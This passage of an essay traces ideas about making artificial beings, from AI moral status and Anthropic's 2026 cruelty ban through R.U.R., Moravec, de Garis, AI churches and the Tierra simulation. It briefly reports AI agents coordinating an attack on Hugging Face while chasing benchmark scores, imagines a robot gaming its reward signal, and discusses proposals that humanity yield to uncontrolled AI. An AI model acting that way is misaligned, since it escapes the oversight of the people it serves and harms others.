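The first step is hard to deny, because denying it would make morality arbitrary. The dispute is over which facts are relevant. Schwitzgebel and Garza think only psychological and social facts are, such as whether a being can feel pain or belongs to a community. Ashkenazi's test for murder, which depended on whether a being formed in a womb, would fail on this view. To show that artificial origin doesn't matter, they imagine replacing someone's brain bit by bit with artificial parts that do the same job. No single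 replacement seems to take away any of the person's rights, so a wholly artificial person could have them all. The argument works only if consciousness survives the replacements, which some philosophers would dispute.

A religious believer might say that God gives humans a higher status. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that a god who ranked two psychologically identical beings differently would be "morally deficient". This answer is insufficient, because someone who thinks the image of God is a role God has assigned to humans doesn't claim that it depends on their psychology.

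Critics of the second step say that machines can't have consciousness, free will or real insight. Defenders reply that the best-known arguments for this are aimed at particular kinds of machine. The philosopher John Searle argues that shuffling symbols isn't enough for understanding, but allows that some other kind of machine might understand. Another objection is that destroying an AI is less serious because people can back it up. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that someone could build an AI without a backup. They concede that the ability to copy an AI probably would affect what people owe it, and today's language models can be copied.

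One objection to the fourth step is that the AI owes its maker everything. Suppose a robot costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to run, and after two years its owner shuts it down to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. According to the objection, the robot can't complain, because it has had two good years it would otherwise have missed. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the owner to a couple, Ana and Vijay, who have a son, give him eight happy years, and on his ninth birthday decide they would rather have a boat. They kill him painlessly and argue that they would never have had him if they had known they would have to keep supporting him. Nobody would accept this argument, because giving someone life doesn't entitle you to take it back.

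The parental comparison is weaker at the fifth step. Parents owe a child so much partly because it is helpless, and Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that an AI with mature judgment from its first day would be different. Where the maker controls the AI's features and surroundings, they prefer to compare the maker to a god. If the characters in a computer game were conscious, the player would have a god's duty not to let them suffer needlessly. *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (Witkowski and Schwitzgebel, 2024) extends the idea to simpler artificial life, whose makers might owe it what an owner owes a pet.

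A maker could try to escape these duties by building an AI that only wants to serve. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), are especially worried about an AI made to "cheerfully sacrifice itself" for its creators. Like Pygmalion's statue, such an AI would be more agreeable than Victor's creature, but it would have no more say in how it was made.

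### A ban on cruelty to Claude

All of this is about possible AIs and leaves open whether any existing system qualifies. That question became a practical dispute in October 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced new rules in its *2026 Usage Policy update*, including a ban from 12 November on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its Claude models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the ban covers only extreme cases with "no discernible purpose". Users may still get frustrated, write dark fiction or test the models.

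Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*, reports that Anthropic enforces its ban on cruelty to Claude mainly by letting Claude end the conversation, an ability it first gave two models in August 2025. Anthropic calls Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain". It has promised to keep the weights of retired models, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. Those promises are closer to a creator's duty than the ban is, because they bind Anthropic rather than its customers.

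Three weeks before the ban, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, had attacked Anthropic's approach in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026). He objects to the company training Claude with a document that says the model may be a being whose interests count. He argues that Claude then repeats this uncertainty and its developers treat the repetition as a sign of an inner self. He also complains that they teach Claude to act like a person, and argues that consciousness is very likely biological.

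The point about circularity is good. If a company trains a model to say it might be conscious, the model's saying so is hardly evidence. But that leaves the question open, and Suleyman states flatly that AIs are not conscious, then concedes further down that the science isn't settled.

His other argument is that a powerful AI that believes it has rights may be impossible to contain. He cites the roughly 1,200 AI agents that coordinated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, and asks readers to imagine that they had also believed humans were imprisoning them. The incident is alarming, but by his own account the agents were trying to score well on a benchmark. They got out of control without any thought of rights, so the case isn't evidence of how much worse such thoughts would make things. It is also unclear whether a company could keep the idea from a model by leaving it out of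 the training document, since the model could find it elsewhere, as Shelley's creature did in a book.

Still, the two sides are closer than they seem. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend that nobody build an AI whose moral status is unclear, because people will either neglect a being that matters or make sacrifices for one that doesn't. Anthropic describes Claude's moral status as unclear. Suleyman wants AI to remain something that clearly doesn't matter morally, which would satisfy their rule if he is right that AI doesn't matter morally now.

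### From old Rossum to young Rossum

Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal, and their name comes from *robota*, a Czech word for drudgery. The play opens on an island where a factory makes them by the thousand. Helena Glory arrives hoping to free them. Domin, the general manager, tells her that old Rossum discovered a substance that behaved like living matter and tried to make a man with it to prove that God was unnecessary. Rossum insisted on copying every organ and spent ten years on the work, but the man lived for three days.

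In *R.U.R.*, old Rossum wanted to rival God by making a human being. Young Rossum, an engineer, thought this was ridiculous. He wanted to own a labour force, and a worker doesn't need to feel happy, play the piano or go for walks. So he left all that out to make a cheaper product, and only his project made money.

Domin means well. He expects robots to make goods so cheap that poverty will disappear and people will be free to perfect themselves. Alquist, the company's builder, objects that there was something good in service and something great in humility. Domin replies that people remaking the world can't stop to count what is lost.

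### The births stop first

The next act begins years later. Domin has most of what he wanted, and robots do the work. Governments have also armed them, and robot soldiers have slaughtered civilians. Helena learns from a newspaper that no births were recorded in the past week. Her devout old servant, Nana, calls it a punishment from God. Alquist says people have stopped having children because humans are no longer needed.

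This is a poor forecast, since the play doesn't explain how cheap goods would make a whole species infertile. It makes more sense as a comment on how young Rossum judged people. He valued the work they could do and discarded everything else about them as waste. By that standard, people aren't worth much once something else does the work better. The robot Radius applies the same standard, learned from his makers, when he later tells Helena that humans are weaker and less skilful than robots and do nothing but give orders.

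Helena burns old Rossum's manuscript, hoping that if the factory can't make more robots, people will have children again, but she is too late. At her request, a scientist, Dr Gall, had already altered some of the robots to make them more human, and these lead the revolt. The robots surround the managers' house, much as the overworked gods surround Enlil's in *Atrahasis*, and kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Humans had already stopped having children, so the people the robots kill would have been the last generation anyway.

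Čapek thought audiences missed this side of the play. After a public discussion in London that included George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton, he wrote that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R.* page.

### A new Adam and Eve

The robots win and then find that they can't replace themselves. They wear out, they don't reproduce, and the instructions for making them have been burned. They beg Alquist to rediscover how to make robots, but he can't. Then he meets two unusual robots, Primus and a second Helena, whom Gall had modelled on the first. Alquist threatens to dissect one of them, and each offers to die in the other's place. He sends them out into the world as Adam and Eve.

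In the Czech original he then reads aloud from Genesis about God creating humans in his image, and rejoices that life will go on. The project that ends with this reading began as an attempt to prove that God was unnecessary. According to Seton Hill University, the 1923 translation that many English readers read toned down the ending considerably.

Primus and Helena earn their new names by caring about each other, which young Rossum would have counted as a defect because it is no use in a factory. The scene therefore rejects his standard, but only after the robots have killed every human except Alquist. It also makes humanity an ancestor, a role nobody in the play chooses. Alquist blesses the couple with no other human left to object, and he doesn't know whether they can have children.

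## Machines as children and as gods, from Samuel Butler to Anthony Levandowski

Some of the people who later built real robots welcomed the idea of being replaced by them, which nobody in *R.U.R.* intends. They thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children and believed people should be glad to leave them everything. One engineer, Anthony Levandowski, founded a church to worship such machines.

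### Butler's successors

Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, imagined machines taking over from humans almost sixty years before Čapek did. He was living in New Zealand, where he had got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about machine evolution. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius.

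In the letter, Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. People take the place of natural selection by keeping and improving the designs that serve them best. He suggests that watches may drive clocks to extinction. He asks what will succeed humans as rulers of the earth, and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

Butler predicts that these successors will be morally better than people, with no jealousy, greed or guilt. Humans will be to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans now, and he cheerfully expects them to be better off, since people generally treat their animals kindly. He adds that the human use of meat has made animals happier. The machines will be kind because they need humans to feed them, repair them and build their young. Butler admits that this protection might not last, since nothing would please the human race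 more than "a fertile union between two steam engines", which would let machines reproduce without human help.

Near the end of the letter, Butler calls for a war to the death in which people destroy every machine. He says that readers who reply that this is impossible prove they are already slaves. But needing machines doesn't prove that people are enslaved to them, since people also need wheat and are not its slaves. Butler was surely joking in part, but it is hard to tell which parts he meant seriously.

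Samuel Butler imagined humans breeding machines that would later take over their dominant position and keep humans as people keep animals. The machines inherit nothing else from their makers. Another century passed before anyone described such machines as humanity's children.

### What a mind child inherits

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did this in *Mind Children* (1988) and condensed the argument into an article, *After Life* (1989). He argues that for billions of years, living things passed on information about what had worked through DNA, which changes slowly and by chance. Then animals evolved nervous systems that could learn, some began to learn from each other, and humans added language and eventually computers. Cultural change now produces in years what took biological evolution millions of years, and culture doesn't have to stay in human bodies. Moravec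 therefore sees a robot that takes over human knowledge as an heir, able to design cleverer children of its own.

Moravec expected the heirs to adopt human values too. In a later book, *Robot*, he wrote that intelligent machines would "learn our skills, and share our goals and values" (quoted by the bookselling site AbeBooks). *After Life* sketches how this might work. A robot's software would make it repeat whatever had led to a success signal and avoid whatever had led to a trouble signal. Its owner could trigger these signals by saying "good" or "bad". If the robot could also model other minds, engineers could make signs of distress in the model trigger the trouble signal, and the robot would learn to be kind.

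The system might also learn to avoid rooms where people are upset, raising its score in a way nobody wanted. Comparing machines to children tends to hide this problem, because human children are usually born with a capacity for affection that no engineer had to specify.

Moravec based his dates on a calculation about the eye. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each updated ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to work out one update. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, so he chose a compromise factor of 10,000. He concluded that a machine would need ten trillion instructions per second to do a brain's work. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would reach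 the required speed around 2010 and a personal computer around 2030.

The factor of 10,000 is a guess, and speed alone doesn't make a machine intelligent. But the hardware forecast was, if anything, cautious, since supercomputers passed ten trillion operations per second in the early 2000s. Moravec was less accurate about robots, expecting a general-purpose one within about a decade. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained in *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* that many of the book's ideas for building tiny computers "involve wishful thinking".

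### Moving a mind into a machine

Besides leaving an inheritance, Moravec hoped to spend "a few eons" exploring the universe, rather than "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while they explained their discoveries in baby talk. He argued that genetic engineering wouldn't let humans keep up, because a redesigned human made of protein would still be "a second-rate kind of robot". A brain transplant into a robot body would leave the patient with the same slow brain.

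So he imagined an operation to get the mind out of the brain. The patient is awake, and a robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the exposed brain. The hand scans the top few millimetres, and the surgeon writes a program that imitates this layer and runs it on a computer beside the table. The program receives the same inputs as the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

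The patient then gets a button that, when pressed, makes electrodes override the layer and send the program's signals to the rest of the brain instead. Once the patient is satisfied that this feels no different, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the unused tissue and moves down to the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand, the body goes into spasms and dies, and the patient wakes up in a new body.

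The slow pace is important to the argument because, as in the bit-by-bit brain replacement that Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine, no single step seems to kill anybody. The button Moravec offers as reassurance can't provide much. Patients report how they feel by speaking or moving, and those actions depend on the signals that leave the layer. The program reproduces those signals, so a patient whose experience had faded would still say that everything felt fine.

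Copies cause another difficulty. Moravec points out that the finished program could run on several machines at once, or be stored on tape as a backup in case of accidents. But if the surgeon switched the copy on while the original brain was still intact, the patient would have something like a twin, and probably wouldn't agree to die just because the twin would survive. Moravec would say that both are the patient, which is coherent but may not comfort the original.

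By the end of the article it isn't clear that any individual survives, even the patient who had the operation to avoid missing the future. Transferred people think a thousand times faster, make themselves slower to get bored, and swap memories until they remember "mostly other people's experiences". Dolphins, elephants and perhaps giant squid contribute their thoughts, and the simplest organisms contribute their DNA. All of them gradually merge into a single civilization that spreads out from the sun, "converting nonlife into mind".

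Some people in Silicon Valley still hold this hope. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a recent dinner party for people who work in AI. One guest said the host marvelled that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, since they could upload their minds instead. The host considered this good luck, though the end of births is a catastrophe in *R.U.R.*

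### Parenthood or defeat

Moravec expects robots to displace the humans who stay as they are, and he writes in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, which introduces *Robot*, that this could happen "rather quickly". He says the prospect alarms him less than it does many people, because the machines will be "our progeny", built "in our image and likeness". The phrase is from Genesis 1:26, but here humans take God's place as the creator. He thinks people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

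People might first have a comfortable retirement, creating "tame" superintelligences that support them for a while, as some grown children look after elderly parents. But he thinks the future belongs to "wild" intelligences that humans don't control.

Moravec can call this parenthood because parents normally hope that their children will outdo and outlive them. Being surpassed fulfills that hope, whereas a rival would lose the power he was trying to keep. On this view, whether the end of humanity is a tragedy depends a good deal on whether people can see themselves in their successors.

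Human children, however, don't usually cause their parents' deaths, while Moravec's machines would be at least partly responsible for their makers' disappearance. The machines would also replace people who had no part in making them, which human children don't do. An engineer who thinks of a robot as a child may leave it everything the engineer owns, but has no right to give it other people's lives.

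Moravec has a better case over very long stretches of time. Nearly every species that has ever lived is extinct, and if humanity can't last forever, it may be better to leave behind something that remembers it than to leave nothing. This is a reason to want heirs eventually, but not to step aside for them early.

### Minsky's children and de Garis's gods

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Marvin Minsky (1994), one of the founders of AI research, predicts that people will turn themselves into machines by replacing their worn-out organs, then parts of their brains, and finally all of their brains. He therefore sees little sense in talking about "us" and "them", or in asking which will replace the other.

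Minsky thought copying a brain would be easier than it sounds. Each system in the brain has evolved to ignore most of the details of the smaller systems it depends on, so a copy could leave those details out. There may also be surprisingly little to store. In experiments that Thomas Landauer reviewed, people never learned and remembered more than about two bits of information per second for long. At that rate, someone who studied twelve hours a day for a hundred years would learn less than a compact disc can hold. The experiments tested memory for texts, pictures and sounds, but Minsky saw no reason why skills such as skiing should be different. He admitted that nobody had a well-founded estimate.

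In this version nobody has to bow out if everyone wants to become a machine, but Minsky's informal polls suggest that not everyone does. At least three quarters of his audiences seemed to think human lives were already long enough. He found this worrying, and asked whether people so resigned to dying might be dangerous. His scientist friends, by contrast, said they could use many more centuries to work on their problems.

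Minsky answers the question in his title by saying that robots will inherit the earth, but "they will be our children". He adds that people owe their minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and must make sure that this work doesn't end in "meaningless waste". He is more concerned with what makers owe the dead than with what they owe the beings they make, which is the question Shelley's creature raises. But the creatures that lived before us weren't working towards anything, and it is hard to see why their struggles would be wasted if people carried on being human.

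Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains in Japan and then China, began writing about the same future in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). He calls the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and compares them to gods instead of children. In *The Artilect War*, a later conference paper, he estimates that an artilect the size of an asteroid could process a trillion trillion trillion times as many bits per second as a human brain.

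De Garis expects humanity to split over whether to build artilects. The Cosmists will want to build them, treating the project as a "scientist's religion" in which humanity is a stepping stone to something higher. The Terrans will fear that artilects might exterminate people as pests. A third group, the Cyborgs, will try to become artilects themselves. The Terrans can win only before artilects exist, so they will have to strike first. The Cosmists will know this and arm themselves, and de Garis predicts that the resulting war will kill billions of people.

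This is Butler's war on the machines told seriously, with humans on both sides. The predicted death toll is an extrapolation from the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars, which is very weak evidence. But the Terrans' complaint is serious, because the Cosmists would risk everyone's lives and not only their own.

De Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, despite the risk that they might wipe it out. Generally 40 to 60 percent voted yes, which is a large share given the risk, although people who attend talks about artilects are hardly typical.

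### Apocalyptic AI

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci thinks these forecasts follow the pattern of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which God reveals how the present age will end. He calls them Apocalyptic AI, and traces them mainly to Moravec and to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised Moravec's ideas. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identifies three elements of the early writing and finds all three in popular books on robotics.

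One is alienation from the present world. In 4 Ezra, a Jewish book from around the end of the first century, an angel says that the ways through this world have become narrow, sorrowful and toilsome. Moravec complains about biology. Neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, and even a new robot body would leave people with "the limited and fixed intelligence of the human brain".

Another is the hope for a new world. In Revelation, John sees a new heaven and a new earth, where there is no more death, mourning or pain. Moravec describes a "Mind Fire" that burns across the universe, and Kurzweil describes the universe "waking up".

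The last is a purified body for life there. Paul tells the Christians in Corinth that the dead will rise imperishable and that the living will change "in the twinkling of an eye". Moravec's patient wakes in a "shiny new body of the style, color, and material of your choice".

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that events in Revelation and Apocalyptic AI follow a similar order. In Revelation, Jesus reigns for a thousand years before the old earth passes away. In Apocalyptic AI, technology creates a paradise on earth before it overthrows biological life, much as Moravec has humans retire comfortably before the wild intelligences arrive.

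Moravec's account differs from the biblical one. Revelation includes a last judgment, but Moravec offers the operation without asking whether anyone deserves it. Paul expects people to keep their identities when they rise from the dead, whereas Moravec expects them to merge eventually. Geraci and Robinson themselves cite the theologian Noreen Herzfeld, who found that such promises conflict with most of what Christians hope for after death.

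Geraci and Robinson say that Moravec and Kurzweil "borrow their structure" from apocalyptic writing. Resemblance alone can't prove this historical claim. Anyone who hates being slow and mortal will probably dream of a better place and a better body, even without the Bible. A shared detail that neither story needs would be better evidence, just as two students who make the same strange mistake have probably copied. The two stages look like such a detail, but Moravec has his own reason for them. He thinks people might keep some machines tame for a while but not forever.

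Moravec's vocabulary is more suggestive of religious influence. Besides using the phrase "image and likeness", he calls the coming future "postbiological or even supernatural" in a passage of *Mind Children* that Rasmus quotes in a review. Still, people who have never read the Bible use such words. Geraci, in an essay for CenSAMM, a British centre that studies apocalyptic movements, says that Arthur C. Clarke and other science fiction writers influenced Moravec, who first published his argument in the science fiction magazine *Analog* in 1978. If religious stories did influence Moravec, they probably did so through science fiction.

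Geraci's 2018 CenSAMM essay gives his own view on whether the forecast is true. He thinks the parallels with religious prophecy "call into question" the prospect of transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies, since no apocalyptic vision has ever come true. But he considers a measured trend "at least more promising" than somebody's vision in the night. He still doubts the trend because exponential growth can't go on forever, resources are limited, and it is a huge leap from suggesting replies to emails, which Kurzweil's team at Google was working on, to building godlike machines. Asked whether biological life will give way to digital life, he answers "Probably not".

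The failure of past prophecies is weak evidence against Moravec's forecast, because the prophets relied on revelation while he relied on a calculation that anyone can check. Geraci's practical doubts are stronger, but some have weakened since 2018, when he thought Moravec's vision looked little closer than it had in the 1980s. AI has since gone far beyond email replies and does a great deal of the intellectual work that Moravec expected of it, so his forecast about machine intelligence looks much better. But nobody has moved a human mind into a machine, so the part of the forecast that most resembles the resurrection of the dead doesn't look much better than it did in 2018.

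### Way of the Future

While Geraci found a religious pattern in books about robots, Anthony Levandowski, one of the engineers behind Google's self-driving car, registered a religion. According to Dezeen, he filed papers for Way of the Future in California in September 2015. The public heard about it only two years later, when Wired found the papers. The church's mission, according to Solon (2017) in The Guardian, was to promote "the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society by understanding and worshipping the Godhead.

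In May 2017 the church sent a second set of papers to the US tax authority, according to a Wired report repeated in Christian News Network's *Former Google Engineer Creating ‘Way of the Future Church’*. The papers list Levandowski as "Dean" and chief executive, and the planned activities include funding research to help create the god. He was also writing a scripture called "The Manual", according to Patheos' *The Church of Artificial Intelligence Develops Its Theology* (2017).

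Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, quotes Levandowski's argument that future AI "will effectively be a god". Levandowski asked what else you would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. But great intelligence isn't much of a reason to worship something. Jews and Christians worship God as their creator and as perfectly good, whereas Levandowski's god would be made by its own worshippers and could be extremely clever without being good.

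Levandowski also gives practical reasons for his church. In interview excerpts on the blog Afflictor, he hopes that the machine will regard people as "its beloved elders" and let them keep their rights. He expects it to favour those who helped it into power, and asks, "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" HillFaith's *Artificial Intelligence Church Founder Removes God From His Driver-less Cars Vision* quotes the website of the church, which promises a "peaceful and respectful transition" to a planet that people and machines run together.

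Butler also compared future humans to domestic animals, but in his account they were safe as long as the machines needed them. In Levandowski's, humans depend entirely on the machine's goodwill, so they have to start earning it early. Their obligations also change, from the care parents owe the being they make to the devotion of worshippers hoping for favours. Levandowski wants both relationships at once, with a god that honours its father and mother. Combining them seems risky, because someone who has declared a child a god has given up much of a parent's standing to tell it that it is behaving badly.

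Religious critics call this idolatry. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, religionprof (2026) worries less that AI will rebel than that people "will treat the work of their hands as divine". The prophet Isaiah made fun of a man who cooks his dinner over half a log and prays to the other half. That joke depends on the wood being unable to do anything, so it wouldn't apply to a capable machine. But an idol also lets its makers avoid responsibility for their own decisions, and an idol that gives good advice would make this much easier.

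*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats Levandowski's Way of the Future as more extreme than the successionists it discusses, such as Daniel Faggella, who are open to AI replacing humanity. It also warns, reasonably, that an ideology of handing humanity's goals over to AI could soon gain support. But the ranking is odd, because Levandowski, though more extreme in his devotion to AI, wanted humans to stay and keep their rights.

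The church doesn't seem to have done much. It had $175,172 in its account in 2017 and gave exactly that amount to the NAACP Legal Defense and Education Fund when it closed, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted on Slashdot. Levandowski began closing the church in June 2020, and it formally ceased to exist at the end of that year, according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). In November 2023 he announced a new church with the same name. He claimed it had "a couple thousand people", according to Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI*.

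### From churches to chatbots

Other groups have appeared since. Fokus' *Anden i maskinen* (2026), a Swedish magazine article, lists Theta Noir and the Church of Molt alongside Way of the Future as new movements that worship AI as a god. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Spirituality*, Theta Noir awaits an AI deity called MENA, a kind and all-powerful ruler. But the group began as an art project, and Coyne (2026), in *AI nature cult*, says it plays with the religious tone of other people's talk about AI. Outsiders can't easily tell how many members believe in MENA and how many are taking part in the art.

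Governments may have to decide such questions if these groups ask for legal recognition. *If Not a Religion, Then What?* (2025) considers three ways a state might refuse. The state could call a group a parody, like the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, call it a sham, or restrict it as a danger to public order.

For *Prompts and Prayers* (2026), Chereș, Groza and colleagues collected 2,051 posts and comments about AI from six Reddit forums, including ones on futurism, philosophy and Christianity. They used a language model to extract 7,857 religious or spiritual statements, then grouped similar statements into 29 clusters. They found parallels between prompts and prayers, between chatbots and oracles, and between the singularity (the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence) and the apocalypse. They concluded that new belief systems are forming around AI.

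The study shows that people talk this way but can't show how many do, because Chereș and colleagues found their texts by searching for phrases such as "AI god", "worship AI" and "pray to AI". Religious language was therefore bound to turn up, which also undermines their claim that the religious framing arose from the discussions themselves. Some search phrases in the prayer and ritual category, such as "I ask AI for life advice", aren't necessarily religious.

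Asking a chatbot for advice is much more common than joining a church of AI. Shipley (2026), in *The Guru in Your Pocket*, cites a Pew survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five under 30, said they use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Shipley, a scholar of religion, asks whether this could be the start of a new kind of religious movement, since people now ask chatbots the questions about grief and meaning that they once took to clergy. But people also take those questions to friends and bartenders, and the survey figures are no evidence that those who ask a chatbot for comfort expect it to take over the earth.

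## Artificial life researchers at the Santa Fe Institute

Geraci found religious patterns in books that roboticists wrote for the public. In the 1990s the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich observed scientists at work, and listened to how they talked, in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike processes in software, machines or chemistry. The field held its first conference in 1987 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists had designed the atomic bomb. The field's best-known home was the Santa Fe Institute, a small research centre less than an hour's drive away.

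### Life as a pattern

The field's boldest claim was that some computer programs are alive. In *Narratives of Artificial Life*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles traces this claim to an assumption made by Christopher Langton, the researcher who did most to organise the field. Langton held that the "logical form" of an organism "can be separated from its material basis", and that being alive depends only on the form. If life is like a game of chess, which is the same game on a wooden board or a screen, then a program with the right organisation would be a living thing, not just a model of one.

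Hayles objects that Langton's argument is partly circular, because he defines life so that the programs qualify and then concludes that they are alive. That is true, but someone who defines life as a kind of carbon chemistry is reasoning in the same way. A better argument for Langton's view is that, unlike most simulations, a program that copies itself really does what it simulates. It makes an actual copy, whereas a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. This supports the claim that programs can reproduce and evolve, but it gives much less support to the claim that they have a metabolism, since they don't build themselves out of food.

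### One program fills a computer

The field's most famous example was Tierra, a program the biologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Ray counted a system as living if it copied itself and could undergo open-ended evolution, producing things its designer hadn't planned.

A random change to one instruction usually breaks an ordinary program, so Ray wrote a simulated computer with a language of only 32 instructions, designed to tolerate such changes. To jump to another part of its code, a program gives a short pattern of zeros and ones instead of a numbered address, and the computer searches nearby for the opposite pattern, so that 0001 leads to 1110. Ray borrowed the idea from the way molecules in a cell fit together. Because the programs could run only on the simulated computer, they couldn't escape and spread as viruses.

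He set aside enough memory for 60,000 instructions, called it the "soup", and put in a single program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor". The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, works out its length, reserves that much empty memory and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then starts running too. After the computer has carried out about 400,000 instructions, the soup holds around 375 of these programs.

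The programs compete for processor time and memory. Each gets a short turn on the processor, and if the turns are equal, shorter programs have an advantage because they take less time to copy themselves. When the memory is about 80 percent full, a routine called the "reaper" begins deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that make the most errors. Ray also made the computer flip random bits in the memory, about one for every 10,000 instructions it carries out and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that a program copies.

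In Tierra, flipping one bit in instruction 42 of the ancestor can be enough to produce a parasite. The flip turns the pattern that marks the start of the copying routine into the pattern that marks the end of the whole program. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much, so its offspring have no copying routine and can't copy themselves on their own. But Tierra stops programs only from overwriting each other, not from running each other's code, so a 45-instruction program close enough to an ancestor can use the ancestor's routine to copy itself.

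Parasites spread quickly because they are short. When they crowd out their hosts, most of them can no longer reproduce, and the hosts recover. Ray found hosts that were immune to parasites, and then a 51-instruction parasite that evaded their immunity. He also found "hyper-parasites". When a parasite borrows a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returns control, so the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. Some later programs could reproduce only next to others of their kind. Then a 27-instruction "cheater" appeared that could sit between two neighbours and capture the processor as it passed from one to the other.

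Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger, "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types". The smallest program to appear had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

Ray wrote that it seemed "rather easy to create life" and that "virtual life is out there, waiting for us to provide environments" in which it can evolve. Tierra produced evolution that nobody had planned, but it is less clear whether that evolution was open-ended, as Ray's definition requires. In his longest runs, program length rose from about 80 instructions to between 400 and 800 and then stayed in that range, and two communities died out.

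### Three layers of story

Hayles points out that Tierra's output was a set of bar graphs showing how many programs of each length existed at a given time. People had to read the code to find out what the programs were doing, and then described it in words such as "mother", "daughter" and "parasite".

She finds stories at three levels. The first is about the program itself, a struggle in which lineages rise and fall. The second is about the field. Langton compared it to chemistry, which could study only natural substances until chemists learned to make new ones. He said biologists had likewise had only one kind of life to study, and now they could make others. The third is about whether humans or their "silicon cousins" will inherit the future.

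Hayles thinks the biological language was part of Tierra's design, not simply added afterwards, because Ray built the program to behave like living things. Some of the terms are therefore quite accurate. A program that can reproduce only by using another program's code is a parasite in a fairly literal sense, and the finding would be the same if Ray had given it a duller name.

The institute also told the story in a 1992 publicity video narrated by Ray. Lightning flickers over a landscape inside a computer, creatures made of solid blocks multiply, and a death's head represents the reaper. Hayles thinks the video follows the script of Genesis, with the lightning as the life force and the creatures obeying the command to be fruitful and multiply. She is probably reading too much into it. Lightning does not appear in the Genesis account, but it does in *Frankenstein* films and in popular pictures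 of how life began in the primeval soup, which is where Ray got the word "soup". Anything that reproduces will also multiply, even without a command. Hayles concedes that the scientists would call the video an artist's picture with no scientific standing.

### An anthropologist at the institute

Helmreich began his fieldwork in 1993. He interviewed Langton, Ray, the computer scientist John Holland and others, went to conferences, and studied several of the simulations closely. His dissertation, *Anthropology Inside and Outside the Looking-Glass Worlds of Artificial Life* (1995), argues that the researchers' models of possible life reflected their own ideas about gender, family, race and the cosmos.

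*Silicon Second Nature* (Helmreich, 2000), first published in 1998, is based on Helmreich's dissertation. It describes a core group of five or six people at the Santa Fe Institute, mostly physicists from Los Alamos in their forties who had been part of the 1960s counterculture. One researcher of that generation compared programming artificial worlds to taking LSD and called it "a spiritual experience". The younger researchers were mostly computer scientists, and almost none of them had training in biology. The older researchers brought up *Frankenstein* and urged caution about making artificial life forms, while many of the younger ones worried more about what armies and credit card companies might do with the technology.

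According to Hayles, many of the people Helmreich interviewed used "world" for any closed system in which simple laws produce complicated results. A simulation is a world in that sense, and because somebody outside it wrote its laws, it is easy to describe that person as a god. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT whose ideas influenced the field, went further and held that our own universe is a program running on a computer we can never observe.

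In *Nerd theology* (1999), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, describes hearing the same kind of talk while researching a book. He says the scientists he met did not necessarily believe in God. A biologist trying to invent digital organisms told him, "When I play god I can crank up the global mutation rate." An artificial life researcher said that even if his world became as complex as the real one, "I'm god". Another, at Apple, had "Microcosmic God", the title of a 1941 science fiction story, printed on his business card.

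Kelly argues that "god" is a technical term in this setting, because people need a word for whoever stands outside a world that somebody made. The word covers several roles. One god sets the starting conditions and only watches, another changes the rules partway through, and another enters the world. This technical sense explains the remark about mutation rates well, since the biologist just means that he can change a setting. It explains Kelly's own conclusions less well, because the word also has a religious meaning for him. He is a Christian, and he reasons that if God made humans in his image, then humans must be creators too, "derivative gods" who may one day make beings that make beings of their own.

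### Fathers without mothers

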